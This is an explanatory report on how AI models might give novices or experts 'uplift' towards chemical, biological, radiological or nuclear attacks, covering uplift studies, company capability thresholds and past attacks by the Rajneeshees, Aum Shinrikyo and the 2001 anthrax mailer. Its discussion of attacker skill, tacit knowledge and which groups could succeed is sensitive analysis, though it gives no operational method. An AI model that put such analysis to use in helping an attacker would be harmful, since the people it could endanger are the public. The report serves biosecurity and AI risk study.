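# Novice Uplift and Expert Uplift: Two Ways AI Could Raise the Risk of Weapons Attacks

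## What are novice uplift and expert uplift?

Novice uplift and expert uplift are two ways in which artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the risk of attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Uplift is how much better a person can do with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Novice uplift moves people with little or no relevant training towards basic competence, so that more people could attempt an attack with some hope of success. Expert uplift makes skilled people faster, more reliable, or able to attempt more harmful projects. AI here mostly means large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

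Researchers disagree about whether novice uplift or expert uplift is more worrying, and some doubt that either is significant yet. They disagree partly because they measure different things, so both terms need careful definitions.

### Uplift as a comparison

A model can answer virology questions better than virologists and still provide no uplift if its user could have found the same answers with a search engine or can't do anything with them. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as the gain in an adversary's capability that comes from the model, beyond what web searches, open literature and community forums already allow.

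To measure uplift, researchers give one group of people access to a model and compare what they achieve with the results of another group that lacks access. If people are assigned to the groups at random, the study is a randomised controlled trial. Without a comparison group, the result is hard to interpret. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, describes a one-hour exercise in which students with no scientific training used chatbots to obtain information relevant to an attack. No similar group was asked to look for the same information on the internet, so the exercise could not show what the chatbots had added. Even a well-run study does not settle how much uplift is too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for relying on "material uplift" as a threshold without specifying what counts.

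Some figures for uplift are ratios and others are differences, which can mislead readers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used a ratio in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that by mid-2025 models might already be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead describes a difference, such as a gain of 15 percentage points in some future trial. Tripling a 0.1% chance of success adds 0.2 percentage points, while tripling a 20% chance adds 40. Readers therefore learn little from a ratio unless they know the baseline. METR notes that the baseline for novices was a major point of disagreement before a laboratory trial helped to establish one.

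### The two claims as terms in a sum

Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, offers a simple way to say what AI changes. Take a scenario for an attack, with its probability and its consequence, and set beside it the same scenario with AI added. AI raises the risk if it raises one of those numbers without lowering the other by more. The two uplift claims become easier to tell apart if one also splits the attackers by skill. Over some fixed period, say a year:

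Expected harm = the sum, over all skill groups, of N × m × p × D

Here N is the number of people in the group, m is the share who intend mass harm and act on it, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage if it does. Group membership depends on the training people already have, so using AI doesn't move anyone from one group to another.

| Term | Novice uplift | Expert uplift |
|---|---|---|
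| People in the group (N) | Unchanged, very large | Unchanged, small |
| Share with intent (m) | Outside the claim | Outside the claim |
| Chance of success (p) | Rises from close to zero | Rises from a higher starting point |
| Damage if successful (D) | Need not change | Rises if AI brings more harmful projects within reach |

Novice uplift raises p among people whose chance of success used to be negligible. It "widens the pool" of capable attackers in the sense that more people pass whatever chance of success we choose as the threshold for "capable." It matters because nearly everyone is a novice, so N is large. Expert uplift raises p and D in a much smaller group. Working faster mostly raises p, because a shorter project is less likely to run out of money or be noticed by the police, and someone who fails early can try again.

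The sum keeps a separate m for each group, which matters for the part of the argument that worries Amodei most. He suggests that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because a person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. If so, m is low exactly where p is high, and this has protected everyone. An AI system that raised p among people with a grievance but no training would break the pattern. This is plausible, but the evidence covers only experts. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, while biological attacks remain extremely rare. That suggests a very low m among experts. It doesn't show whether m is also low among everybody else, because until now a lack of ability would have hidden most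 of their intent.

A change in p may also change m. Sandbrink notes that if AI makes a laboratory feat look more achievable, more groups and individuals might try it, which would raise the chance that one of them succeeds even if the AI is less helpful than they think.

The other terms are also hard to pin down. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports two specialists' estimates of how many Americans in academic biology have both the skill and the access to misuse viral genomes. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people and the other 40 to 70, a roughly hundredfold gap in the size of the expert group even before considering AI's effects. They differed mainly over how difficult one stage of the work is and whether colleagues would notice someone using the laboratory at night.

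Uplift is only one of several factors in risk, so a large uplift need not mean an equally large rise in risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a repeat of the laboratory trial showed fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. We would expect a smaller rise in risk than in uplift because multiplying p for novices does not change what every other group contributes to the sum.

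### Skill and scale of harm

An attacker's skill and the size of the possible harm are separate dimensions. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and the man investigators came to suspect was a biodefence researcher, about as expert as attackers get. The fear about novices is that an unskilled person with a contagious agent could harm many more people. The *Threshold Exceedance Framework* therefore specifies skill and harm separately, with an attacker who has minimal technical training and scenarios that involve at least 100 casualties.

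Sandbrink drew the distinction as a two-by-two grid. He argued that LLMs would mainly make existing capabilities available to more people, while biological design tools would mainly increase the maximum harm anyone could do. These tools are models trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents. Together, LLMs and biological design tools would put that greater harm within reach of more people. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds a similar split in an OpenAI study, between wider access to known threats and more harmful versions of them.

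Sandbrink's 2023 pairing of each tool with one effect has held up less well than the grid itself. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer that he expects people to send their biology questions to AI agents, which will run the specialised tools and explain the results in ordinary language. One product could then help both novices and experts.

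It is also disputed whether AI raises the ceiling at all. Walsh saw no reason to think that an AI tool would produce a design that traditional engineering couldn't reach with enough trial and error, and recommended assuming equal consequences until someone proves otherwise. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers catastrophic risks, Moulange points to AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria and outperformed the best ones previously known, though he calls this a very narrow subdomain of biology. The result makes a higher ceiling more plausible, but it doesn't refute Walsh, who allowed that slower methods might achieve the same thing. If AI only helps experts reach the same designs sooner, it raises p more than D.

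### Tacit knowledge and the two settings for tests

Much of the argument about novices depends on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people gain through practice and mentoring and that is hard to write down. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera gives the example of moving liquid from one container to another, a routine task in biology. The written instructions may say only to do it gently, but how gently depends on the material and the instrument, and a beginner can ruin a sample without ever learning why.

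How much of this knowledge AI can supply depends on what the knowledge consists of. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds: "somatic" knowledge, such as muscle memory; "weak" tacit knowledge, meaning unwritten adjustments that someone could explain if asked; and "communal" knowledge, which arises where several fields of expertise meet. He expects AI assistants to do little to replace muscle memory but thinks they could make the other two kinds less of a barrier.

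Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that definitions reducing tacit knowledge to laboratory tips are far too narrow. She says some personal skill is unconscious and can be passed on only by working side by side for a long time. Communal knowledge belongs to a team and tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and other know-how lies in how an organisation runs its work. Her main case is a Soviet facility at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, which received extensive written protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon but still needed five years to produce it, even with the original designers on site for part of that time.

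The Stepnogorsk staff were trained, so the case suggests that a lack of tacit knowledge holds back more than just novices. It is weaker evidence about small groups, because an industrial weapons programme had to solve problems of scale that a less ambitious attacker would not face. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the laboratory evidence on uplift as mixed and cites an analysis arguing that people overstate the tacit-knowledge barrier.

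These disputes explain why it matters where a test takes place. In silico work is done on a computer or on paper, such as answering questions or designing a plan. A wet lab is a laboratory where people do physical experiments by hand. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is an in silico study. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses the term "real uplift risk" only for what happens in the wet lab, and notes that few public studies have tried to measure it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the largest public wet-lab trial, compares the gap between in silico and wet-lab work to the gap between memorising a driver's manual and driving. In silico results can show that a model supplies knowledge a person lacked, but not that the person can do the physical work.

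### Why most of the evidence comes from biology

Both claims apply in principle to all four kinds of weapon, but nearly all the trials concern biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for prioritizing biology. First, a virus can spread far beyond its initial target, which other weapons can't do. Second, cheaper materials and standard equipment have reduced some of the physical obstacles, so lack of know-how is now a larger share of the difficulty for an attacker. A chatbot can provide know-how but not the rare materials that nuclear weapons require, so we should be cautious about applying results from biology to nuclear weapons.

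Biology also lends itself to experiment, because volunteers can practise relevant skills on harmless stand-ins. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, participants in the Active Site trial worked with a benign agent, but making actual weapon components to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there is substantial uncertainty about the real level of risk, partly because uplift studies are difficult to run and partly because there are material barriers to producing weapons.

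### Who holds which view

Amodei makes both claims but emphasizes novices. He mainly fears that AI will raise the "disturbed loner" to the level of a trained virologist, and adds in a single sentence that experts may become able to cause destruction on a larger scale than before. His claim about current models is more modest. He believes that without safeguards they may be nearing the point where they could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not biology, through the whole process of making a weapon. That person is better described as an intermediate-skill actor, with relevant training but no specialist experience, than as a novice.

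Some biosecurity writers expect experts to get results from AI models before anyone else, because experts know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. If they are right, by the time a study shows that novices have become dangerous, skilled users will have had the same help for some time. Cassidy Nelson, who directs biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the Hindustan Times that people with advanced biology degrees might be more likely to benefit from AI than those with no scientific background. METR wants researchers to start piloting designs for expert-uplift studies now. So far, the argument rests more on reasoning than on measurement. Joe Torres, one of the scientists behind the Active Site trial, says the field lacks good data on whether AI helps most those with laboratory experience or those who are very good at using AI.

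Sceptics think neither effect is large yet. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley cites the demands of physical work and organisation, arguing that a user without basic skills can't judge AI's advice and that an expert must still test it in the lab. Olvera, who interviewed biosecurity practitioners for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, adds that people who want to cause harm tend to choose bombs or guns because biological weapons are hard to aim or time, and that AI also makes bomb and gun attacks easier to plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts. This leaves less room for uplift, but it doesn't make the overall risk smaller.

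Amodei calls the gap between what models make possible and what violent people choose to do the best objection to his view, and allows that months of patient work may be beyond most disturbed individuals. He still thinks this gap is "very flimsy protection", because motives change and organised terrorists have shown patience. 80,000 Hours asked more than a dozen biosecurity experts about AI's impact for its *Anonymous answers* and found no consensus. The sceptical case is also mostly about the present. Even the most doubtful of the specialists Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI that had learned from thousands of experiments, could eventually make hands-on expertise transferable in a way it isn't today.

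## How do analysts and AI companies sort attackers by skill?

"Novice" has no standard definition. People who build risk models, recruit volunteers for studies or write company safety policies use the word for different purposes, so someone can be a novice under one definition and too skilled to qualify under another. A claim that AI does or doesn't help novices is hard to use until we know who counted as a novice.

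### Attackers in a risk model

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research non-profit GovAI, Righetti (2025) sorts attackers in two ways, starting with five types.

| Attacker type | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic home setup | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5, with relevant PhDs | Possibly a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
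| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, possibly with state ties | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | World-class team, probably with state ties | State-of-the-art | $100 million–$10 billion |

Only the step from non-expert to highly skilled individuals is mainly an increase in skill, because team size and budget stay the same. In later steps, staff, buildings and money all increase together, so the scheme can't be used to separate their effects. The budget bands also match the historical record only loosely. Righetti cites an estimate of $35 billion for the Soviet bioweapons programme, more than three times the top of his highest band.

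His calculations cover only "lone wolves", which he defines as individuals or groups of up to five whom no state or terrorist organisation directs. He sorts them by education instead, into people with a doctorate in wet-lab biology (about 150,000 worldwide), people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) (about 20 million), and everyone else (about 200 million). These estimates count only people who could afford the equipment. The middle group is very broad, since it includes both microbiology graduates and software engineers.

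The two schemes put the main boundary in different places. A science graduate and someone who never finished school are the same type of attacker in the first scheme but belong to different groups in the second, where Righetti gives the graduate at least ten times the other person's chance of success in the laboratory.

### Volunteers in a study

Researchers who run a trial need an entry rule they can apply to real applicants. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Amazon researchers and outside weapons specialists study people they call "non-subject matter experts", who have a little technical education in a science that underlies the weapon. The entry rule depends on the kind of weapon. Biology participants must have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant life science, and may have at most an unfinished undergraduate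 degree in the life sciences or equivalent experience. The chemical rule follows the same pattern. Radiological participants need a course that covers radiation, while nuclear participants need no background and may have taken at most two courses in nuclear science.

The team argues that people below the skill floor can't turn a model's guidance into action and would meet obstacles at every stage. It also argues that people above the ceiling already know enough to plan or carry out an attack without AI, so including them would make it hard to separate the model's contribution from their existing ability.

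That second argument is not very convincing, because a comparison group of equally skilled people already accounts for existing ability. Some people above the ceiling are probably also not capable without AI. A finished biology degree puts a person over it, but Righetti estimates that only about one in a hundred STEM graduates could build a known virus in a laboratory without AI. Biology graduates should do better than that average, but probably not so much better that AI couldn't help them.

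Company policy provides a better reason for the study's skill ceiling. Under most developers' frameworks, the test is whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The ceiling fits the study to that test, but it also prevents the study from detecting expert uplift.

More than 2,000 people registered for the study, and vetting left 527 usable entries across the four kinds of weapon. Each participant wrote an attack plan in the role of an invented attacker with a fixed budget, usually $7,500, which is below Righetti's lowest band. One group had only the internet, a second also had a pre-release AI model, and a third planned without the model on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separates help in writing a plan, which the team calls "generative" uplift, from help in improving one, which it calls "revisionist" uplift.

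Sixty-seven experts scored the plans without knowing which ones involved AI. Uplift counted as material only if some score rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. Only radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the least cause for concern. The experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 19% of biological cases and 69% of chemical ones, so good instruction evidently did not guarantee a materially better plan.

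Part of the contrast between weapons may come from who took part, because radiological participants all had some relevant coursework and nuclear participants needed none. A separate test of reliability also used very different thresholds for each weapon. The team set each threshold at the share of past plots in which attackers actually used a weapon, which was 55% for chemical attacks, 26% for biological and 7% for radiological. Experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering a weapon, which was below the chemical threshold but would have met the radiological one.

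Active Site's wet-lab trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), used a different kind of rule. It accepted adults with any level of education if they had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in three standard laboratory techniques. Of the 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, 32% from other STEM fields, and 18% from the humanities or elsewhere, so most had some background in science despite their limited lab experience.

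The same applicant can be eligible under one entry rule and ineligible under the other. A biology student who had spent a summer working in a laboratory would probably qualify as a non-expert for the Amazon team but be too experienced for Active Site. A biology graduate who had studied only theory would be too educated for the Amazon team but eligible for Active Site.

### The companies' thresholds

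Developers use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biology and chemistry. A model reaches High if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It also reaches Critical if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat with no human involved.

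The High level therefore depends on the attacker's skill and applies to known weapons. The first route to Critical combines an expert with a novel weapon, and the second doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because the AI does the work. Neither definition includes the attacker's money. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open up new ones.

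Some expert uplift falls between OpenAI's High and Critical levels. Suppose a model made trained virologists much faster and more reliable at producing a known agent but was of little use to anyone else. It would miss High because it would not enable novices, on the natural reading of that word. It would also miss Critical because it would not produce a new threat or work without people. OpenAI's wording leaves out the more ordinary way AI could make experts more dangerous, which is by making them better at producing known threats.

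The High threshold is also vague about how many novices AI must help. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that it could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, an enormous difference when there are millions of novices. Righetti gives an example of a more exact threshold for laboratory help, which is met if, in a randomised trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can complete a full virus-building exercise by 10 percentage points within three months.

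Measured uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the novice. OpenAI's baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold without being more useful than its competitors. According to the policy comparison in the *Threshold Exceedance Framework*, Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI. Under that baseline, a model that only matched its rivals would provide no uplift, even if all of them were far more helpful than a search engine.

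Other developers in the same comparison have described the attacker differently. The test in Amazon's policy is whether a "non-subject matter expert" could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon, which is the only explicit reliability standard for these weapons among the company policies compared. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy referred to people with an "undergraduate" background, which is close to the science or engineering graduate Amodei describes in his essay. Google DeepMind referred to "medium resourced" actors. Because Amazon and Anthropic were describing an attacker's knowledge and Google DeepMind was describing resources, their descriptions could rank a rich amateur and a poor virologist in opposite orders.

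Most of these supposed novices have studied some science. A "basic relevant technical background", an undergraduate education in STEM and a completed course in microbiology all describe someone with partial training, and many such people are better called intermediate-skill actors. The loner with a grievance and no scientific education, who dominates public discussion of novice uplift, has less training than most of these definitions assume. A model could therefore cross a "novice" threshold without being any use to him. A company could also truthfully report that its model had not crossed the expert threshold while the model was already helping people with degrees.

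### Where recent models stand

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology, even without safeguards. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since rated GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development released on 30 October 2026, as High in biology and chemistry. GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned parameters that determine how a model behaves) as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but it refuses fewer sensitive questions and only approved organisations can use it.

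OpenAI has used its top risk level, Critical, though so far for cybersecurity rather than weapons. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. GPT-Rosalind-6 is also rated Critical in cybersecurity, but one level lower in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI defines High capability by what a novice could do, but the reported evidence for the rating comes from testing the model alone. On one set of questions about biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 answered 78.3% correctly, and Astra, which refused about three times as many questions, answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, so that safety training can't mask the model's knowledge. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85% by that measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. It passed the mark on three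 of four evaluations after this adjustment.

This is a reasonable precaution, but we can't tell from it how many novices could create a threat with the model's help. OpenAI says that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully examine the capacity to cause biological harm. We should read "High" as OpenAI's judgement that the model may be able to enable novices, not as a finding that it has done so.

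The rating is weaker still for chemical weapons. OpenAI says it will prioritise biological evaluations, because biological threats could be more severe, and use them as indicators for the whole category. The Amazon team found that results for one kind of weapon did not predict results for another and concluded that developers should test each separately. Its own model showed material uplift only for radiological weapons, and after the team added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a retest. OpenAI's framework sets no High or Critical level for nuclear and radiological weapons, which it lists for further research.

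These definitions may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still used the labels High and Critical when it released GPT-Rosalind-6.

### One graduate under every scheme

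Suppose a woman has a biology degree but has never worked in a laboratory, and she has no team and a few thousand dollars in savings. She is an intermediate-skill actor, but the schemes do not all put her in the same category.

| Scheme | Who it covers | What it turns on | Where she falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's attacker types | Everyone from small groups of non-experts to world-class teams | Education, team size, facilities and money | Non-expert individual, though short of the minimum budget |
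| Righetti's education groups | Wet-lab biology PhDs, STEM graduates, everyone else | Education | STEM graduate, if she could afford the equipment |
| *Threshold Exceedance Framework* | People between a minimum and a maximum level of study | Education in the relevant science | Too skilled for the biology study, eligible for the nuclear one |
| Hong and colleagues | People with at most two weeks in three laboratory techniques | Hands-on practice | Novice |
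| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Skill, with a known weapon | Novice |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the AI works alone | Novelty of the weapon, or the AI's autonomy | Not the expert it describes |
| Anthropic, earlier wording | People with an undergraduate background | Skill | Covered |
| Google DeepMind | Medium-resourced actors | Resources | Probably too poor |

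The most awkward disagreement is between OpenAI and the Amazon team. The graduate is the sort of person OpenAI's High threshold describes, but the Amazon team would have excluded her from its biology study because it considered such people able to manage without AI. We therefore can't use its biology result to judge whether a model would help her. Active Site's result is more relevant because she could have taken part in that study, but only if her degree had included very few practical classes.

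If her degree were in physics and she had never taken a life science course, Righetti would still count her as a STEM graduate and Active Site would still count her as a novice. But she would be below the Amazon team's minimum for biology instead of above its maximum. Under OpenAI's rule, the answer would depend on whether a physics degree counts as "relevant", which the framework doesn't specify.

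### What a degree leaves out

Righetti classifies attackers by education but acknowledges that they could also be classified by wealth or "agenticness", roughly a person's initiative. He chose education because the literature on expertise discusses it at length and because data on it exist. The biologists and biosecurity specialists he interviewed disagreed sharply about what a degree implies. Some said new students need months to carry out a procedure even under supervision. Others stressed how much talent varies and thought some people without expertise could learn quickly.

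Hands-on practice is a better guide to tacit knowledge than a degree is, but it is specific to particular techniques. Active Site's rule would have admitted a chemist with twenty years at the bench if she had little experience of the three techniques it listed. People also gain practice quickly. The trial offered 39 sessions of four hours each, so if the two-week limit means full-time work, a regular participant would have been too experienced to enrol by about halfway through. "Novice" therefore describes participants' experience at the start of the trial, and a determined attacker wouldn't remain a novice for long either.

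A scheme that records an attacker's degree but not how long they would keep trying may leave out something important. In a survey of experts and forecasters that Righetti draws on, the median respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort and 7% after twelve. Many answers implied that PhDs were more than ten times as likely to succeed as graduates. If the respondents are right, nine extra months of work make almost as much difference as a doctorate. These are opinions rather than measurements, and people who keep going for a year may also be more able to begin with. Righetti notes that beyond two years the distinction between graduates and PhDs blurs, because a graduate could spend the time getting the PhD.

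Money and team size are easier to observe than skill, but they don't measure it. Money buys equipment, and Righetti assumes that about 60% of American wet-lab PhDs have enough of it, compared with 30% of other people. Team size matters if much of the necessary knowledge is held by groups rather than individuals, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, but Righetti's scheme treats a single graduate and five graduates working together as the same type. Active Site required its participants to work independently, so its trial can't show how much a small team would gain.

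There is little evidence so far for also sorting attackers by their fluency with AI, even though the threat involves someone using a chatbot. In exploratory tests on one laboratory task, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience with AI changed how much people benefited from it, and participants who used the models more did not do better. Prior experience of biology made no detectable difference either. But everyone had received four hours of AI training, and 84% of participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of biology experience. Because participants varied so little, the trial could easily have missed a real effect of either AI or biology experience.

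These schemes still use education largely because it can be counted. Governments publish how many people earn degrees each year, but nobody publishes how many have spent two weeks at a laboratory bench or would carry on for a year after repeated failures. To estimate N in the expected-harm sum, analysts need a category they can count, and to estimate p, they need one that predicts success. Education is much more useful for estimating N than p.

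One answer is to count people by education and then subdivide each group by something that predicts success better than education does. Righetti partly does this by calculating his laboratory success rates from how long people would keep trying. But he assumes that PhDs, graduates and everyone else are equally persistent, and concedes that this may be wrong because people who expect to succeed may be willing to make more attempts.

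## How skilled were the people behind past attacks?

Sorting attackers by education is useful only if training predicts what they can do. Three well-documented cases allow a rough check of whether it does: the food poisonings by followers of the guru Rajneesh in Oregon in 1984, the biological and chemical weapons programmes of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo from 1990 to 1995, and the anthrax letters sent through the American post in 2001. The Oregon group had modest medical training and made hundreds of people ill but killed no one. Aum was far richer and had science graduates, but its biological weapons programme failed, and it then killed people with chemical weapons.

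### Oregon, 1984

In September 1984, people in the small Oregon town of The Dalles began to fall ill with salmonella. *A large community outbreak of salmonellosis caused by intentional contamination*, a medical study, counted 751 cases in two waves over about a month, most of them linked to ten restaurants. The county typically reported fewer than five cases a year, according to CHDS's *Rajneeshee Bioterror Attack*, a page from an American homeland security centre. Forty-five people went to hospital. Nobody died, as a local congressman told the House of Representatives in a speech reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *The town that was poisoned*.

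The attackers were prominent members of the commune that Rajneesh's followers had set up in the county. Ma Anand Sheela led them, and Ma Anand Puja, a nurse, organised the poisonings. They hoped to keep enough voters at home for their own candidates to win a county election. The group probably didn't need to spend much, because the commune already had a clinical laboratory. Investigators later found a sample there that was identical to the outbreak strain. A nurse with access to a clinic counts as an intermediate-skill actor in this report.

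The group wanted to make people too ill to vote and had no need to kill them, so the absence of deaths is not a sign of incompetence.

### Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes the cult's biological weapons programme as the most extensive yet uncovered outside a state.

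Much of what we know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, led the team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult. Bleek writes that apparently nobody had questioned the key members in any detail about biology before then, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons that had killed people. Bleek worked on the early stages of the project, so his article isn't an independent check on it.

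Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had a first degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and went on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor. The chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. A 1995 US Senate staff report says he reportedly joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. The report also lists leaders with master's degrees in architecture and artificial intelligence, but says a number of members were poorly educated.

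The cult was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons and built substantial facilities for them. Some of its money and attention went to fantasies. Members visited the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla to research earthquake machines, and the cult bought land in Australia hoping to find uranium.

Aum carried out its first attacks with what it believed was a biological weapon in early 1990, at sites that included Japan's parliament and Narita airport. That autumn, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It revived the biological work in 1992 and attacked again in 1993. None of these attacks is known to have harmed anyone, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well.

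Aum's chemical work ran alongside its biological programme and eventually replaced it. The group released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the combined death toll at 20. Injury counts for Tokyo vary widely. A newspaper column quoted in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) gives 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries, while *Aum Shinrikyo: Once and Future Threat?* gives 12 deaths and just under 3,800 injuries, with nearly 1,000 people needing hospital care. Aum's chemists also tried to assassinate individuals with several other agents but, according to Bleek, never succeeded.

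### The anthrax letters, 2001

Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists. The letters killed five people and injured 17 (Sheridan, *Science review casts doubt on 2001 anthrax case*, 2011). The FBI eventually focused on Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease research institute, who killed himself in 2008 and never stood trial. In February 2010 the Justice Department announced it was closing the case because it had concluded that Ivins acted alone (National Research Council, *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation*, 2011).

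The FBI had asked the Council in 2008 to review the science behind the investigation. The reviewers concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not show definitively where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). KUNC's *FBI faulted for overstating science in anthrax case* (2011) reports that David Relman, the committee's vice chair, said the evidence supported a link between the letters and a flask the FBI had identified but did not prove one. The committee reviewed only the scientific part of the FBI's case, so its findings weaken the case against Ivins but do not clear him.

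This uncertainty matters because the anthrax letters are the best-known example of what one expert might do. If the FBI was right, a specialist working alone killed five people using his employer's laboratory and little of his own money. Limits on what a chatbot will discuss would have done little to stop such a person, so different safeguards are needed. If the FBI was wrong, we don't know how skilled the attacker was, whether anyone helped, or how long the preparation took.

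### Comparing the cases

| Case | People and training | Money and facilities | Time | Organisation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon poisonings | Commune leaders, with a nurse in charge of the work | Existing clinical laboratory | Two waves over about a month | Small inner group | 751 ill, no deaths |
| Aum, biology | Led by a graduate with doctoral studies in virology | Millions of dollars across all weapons, purpose-built facilities | 1990 to 1993, with a long break | Secretive and hierarchical | No known casualties |
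| Aum, chemistry | Led by a chemist with a master's degree | Same budget, custom-built laboratory | Lethal attacks in 1994 and 1995 | The same | 20 deaths, thousands ill |
| Anthrax letters, if the FBI was right | One army scientist | Employer's laboratory | Preparation time uncertain | Alone | 5 deaths, 17 injured |

The Oregon group attempted something much easier than Aum did. It wanted to spread a common illness in one town for a short time, while Aum wanted to kill large numbers of people with a weapon it had to make itself. Because a nurse can have a high chance of succeeding at a modest attack while a virologist has almost none at an ambitious one, the table doesn't show that nurses are more dangerous than virologists.

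Aum's two programmes make a better comparison because they shared a leader, funding and habits of secrecy. CNAS quotes Danzig's explanation for the difference: "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." With chemical weapons, he said, an appropriately trained person can follow the recipe. If he is right, tacit knowledge was a larger obstacle in biology than in chemistry.

But the two programmes also differed in how well their leaders' training fitted the work. Tsuchiya was a chemist leading the chemical programme. Endo had studied viruses, while Aum's main biological projects depended on bacteria, and Bleek says Endo lacked the tacit knowledge for working with them. This report defines an expert as someone with doctoral-level or equivalent experience in the relevant field, so Endo was probably closer to an intermediate-skill actor for this work. Classifying attackers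 by whether they have a biology doctorate would miss this distinction. With only one programme of each kind, we can't tell how much of the biological programme's failure came from biology being harder and how much from the mismatch between Endo's training and the work.

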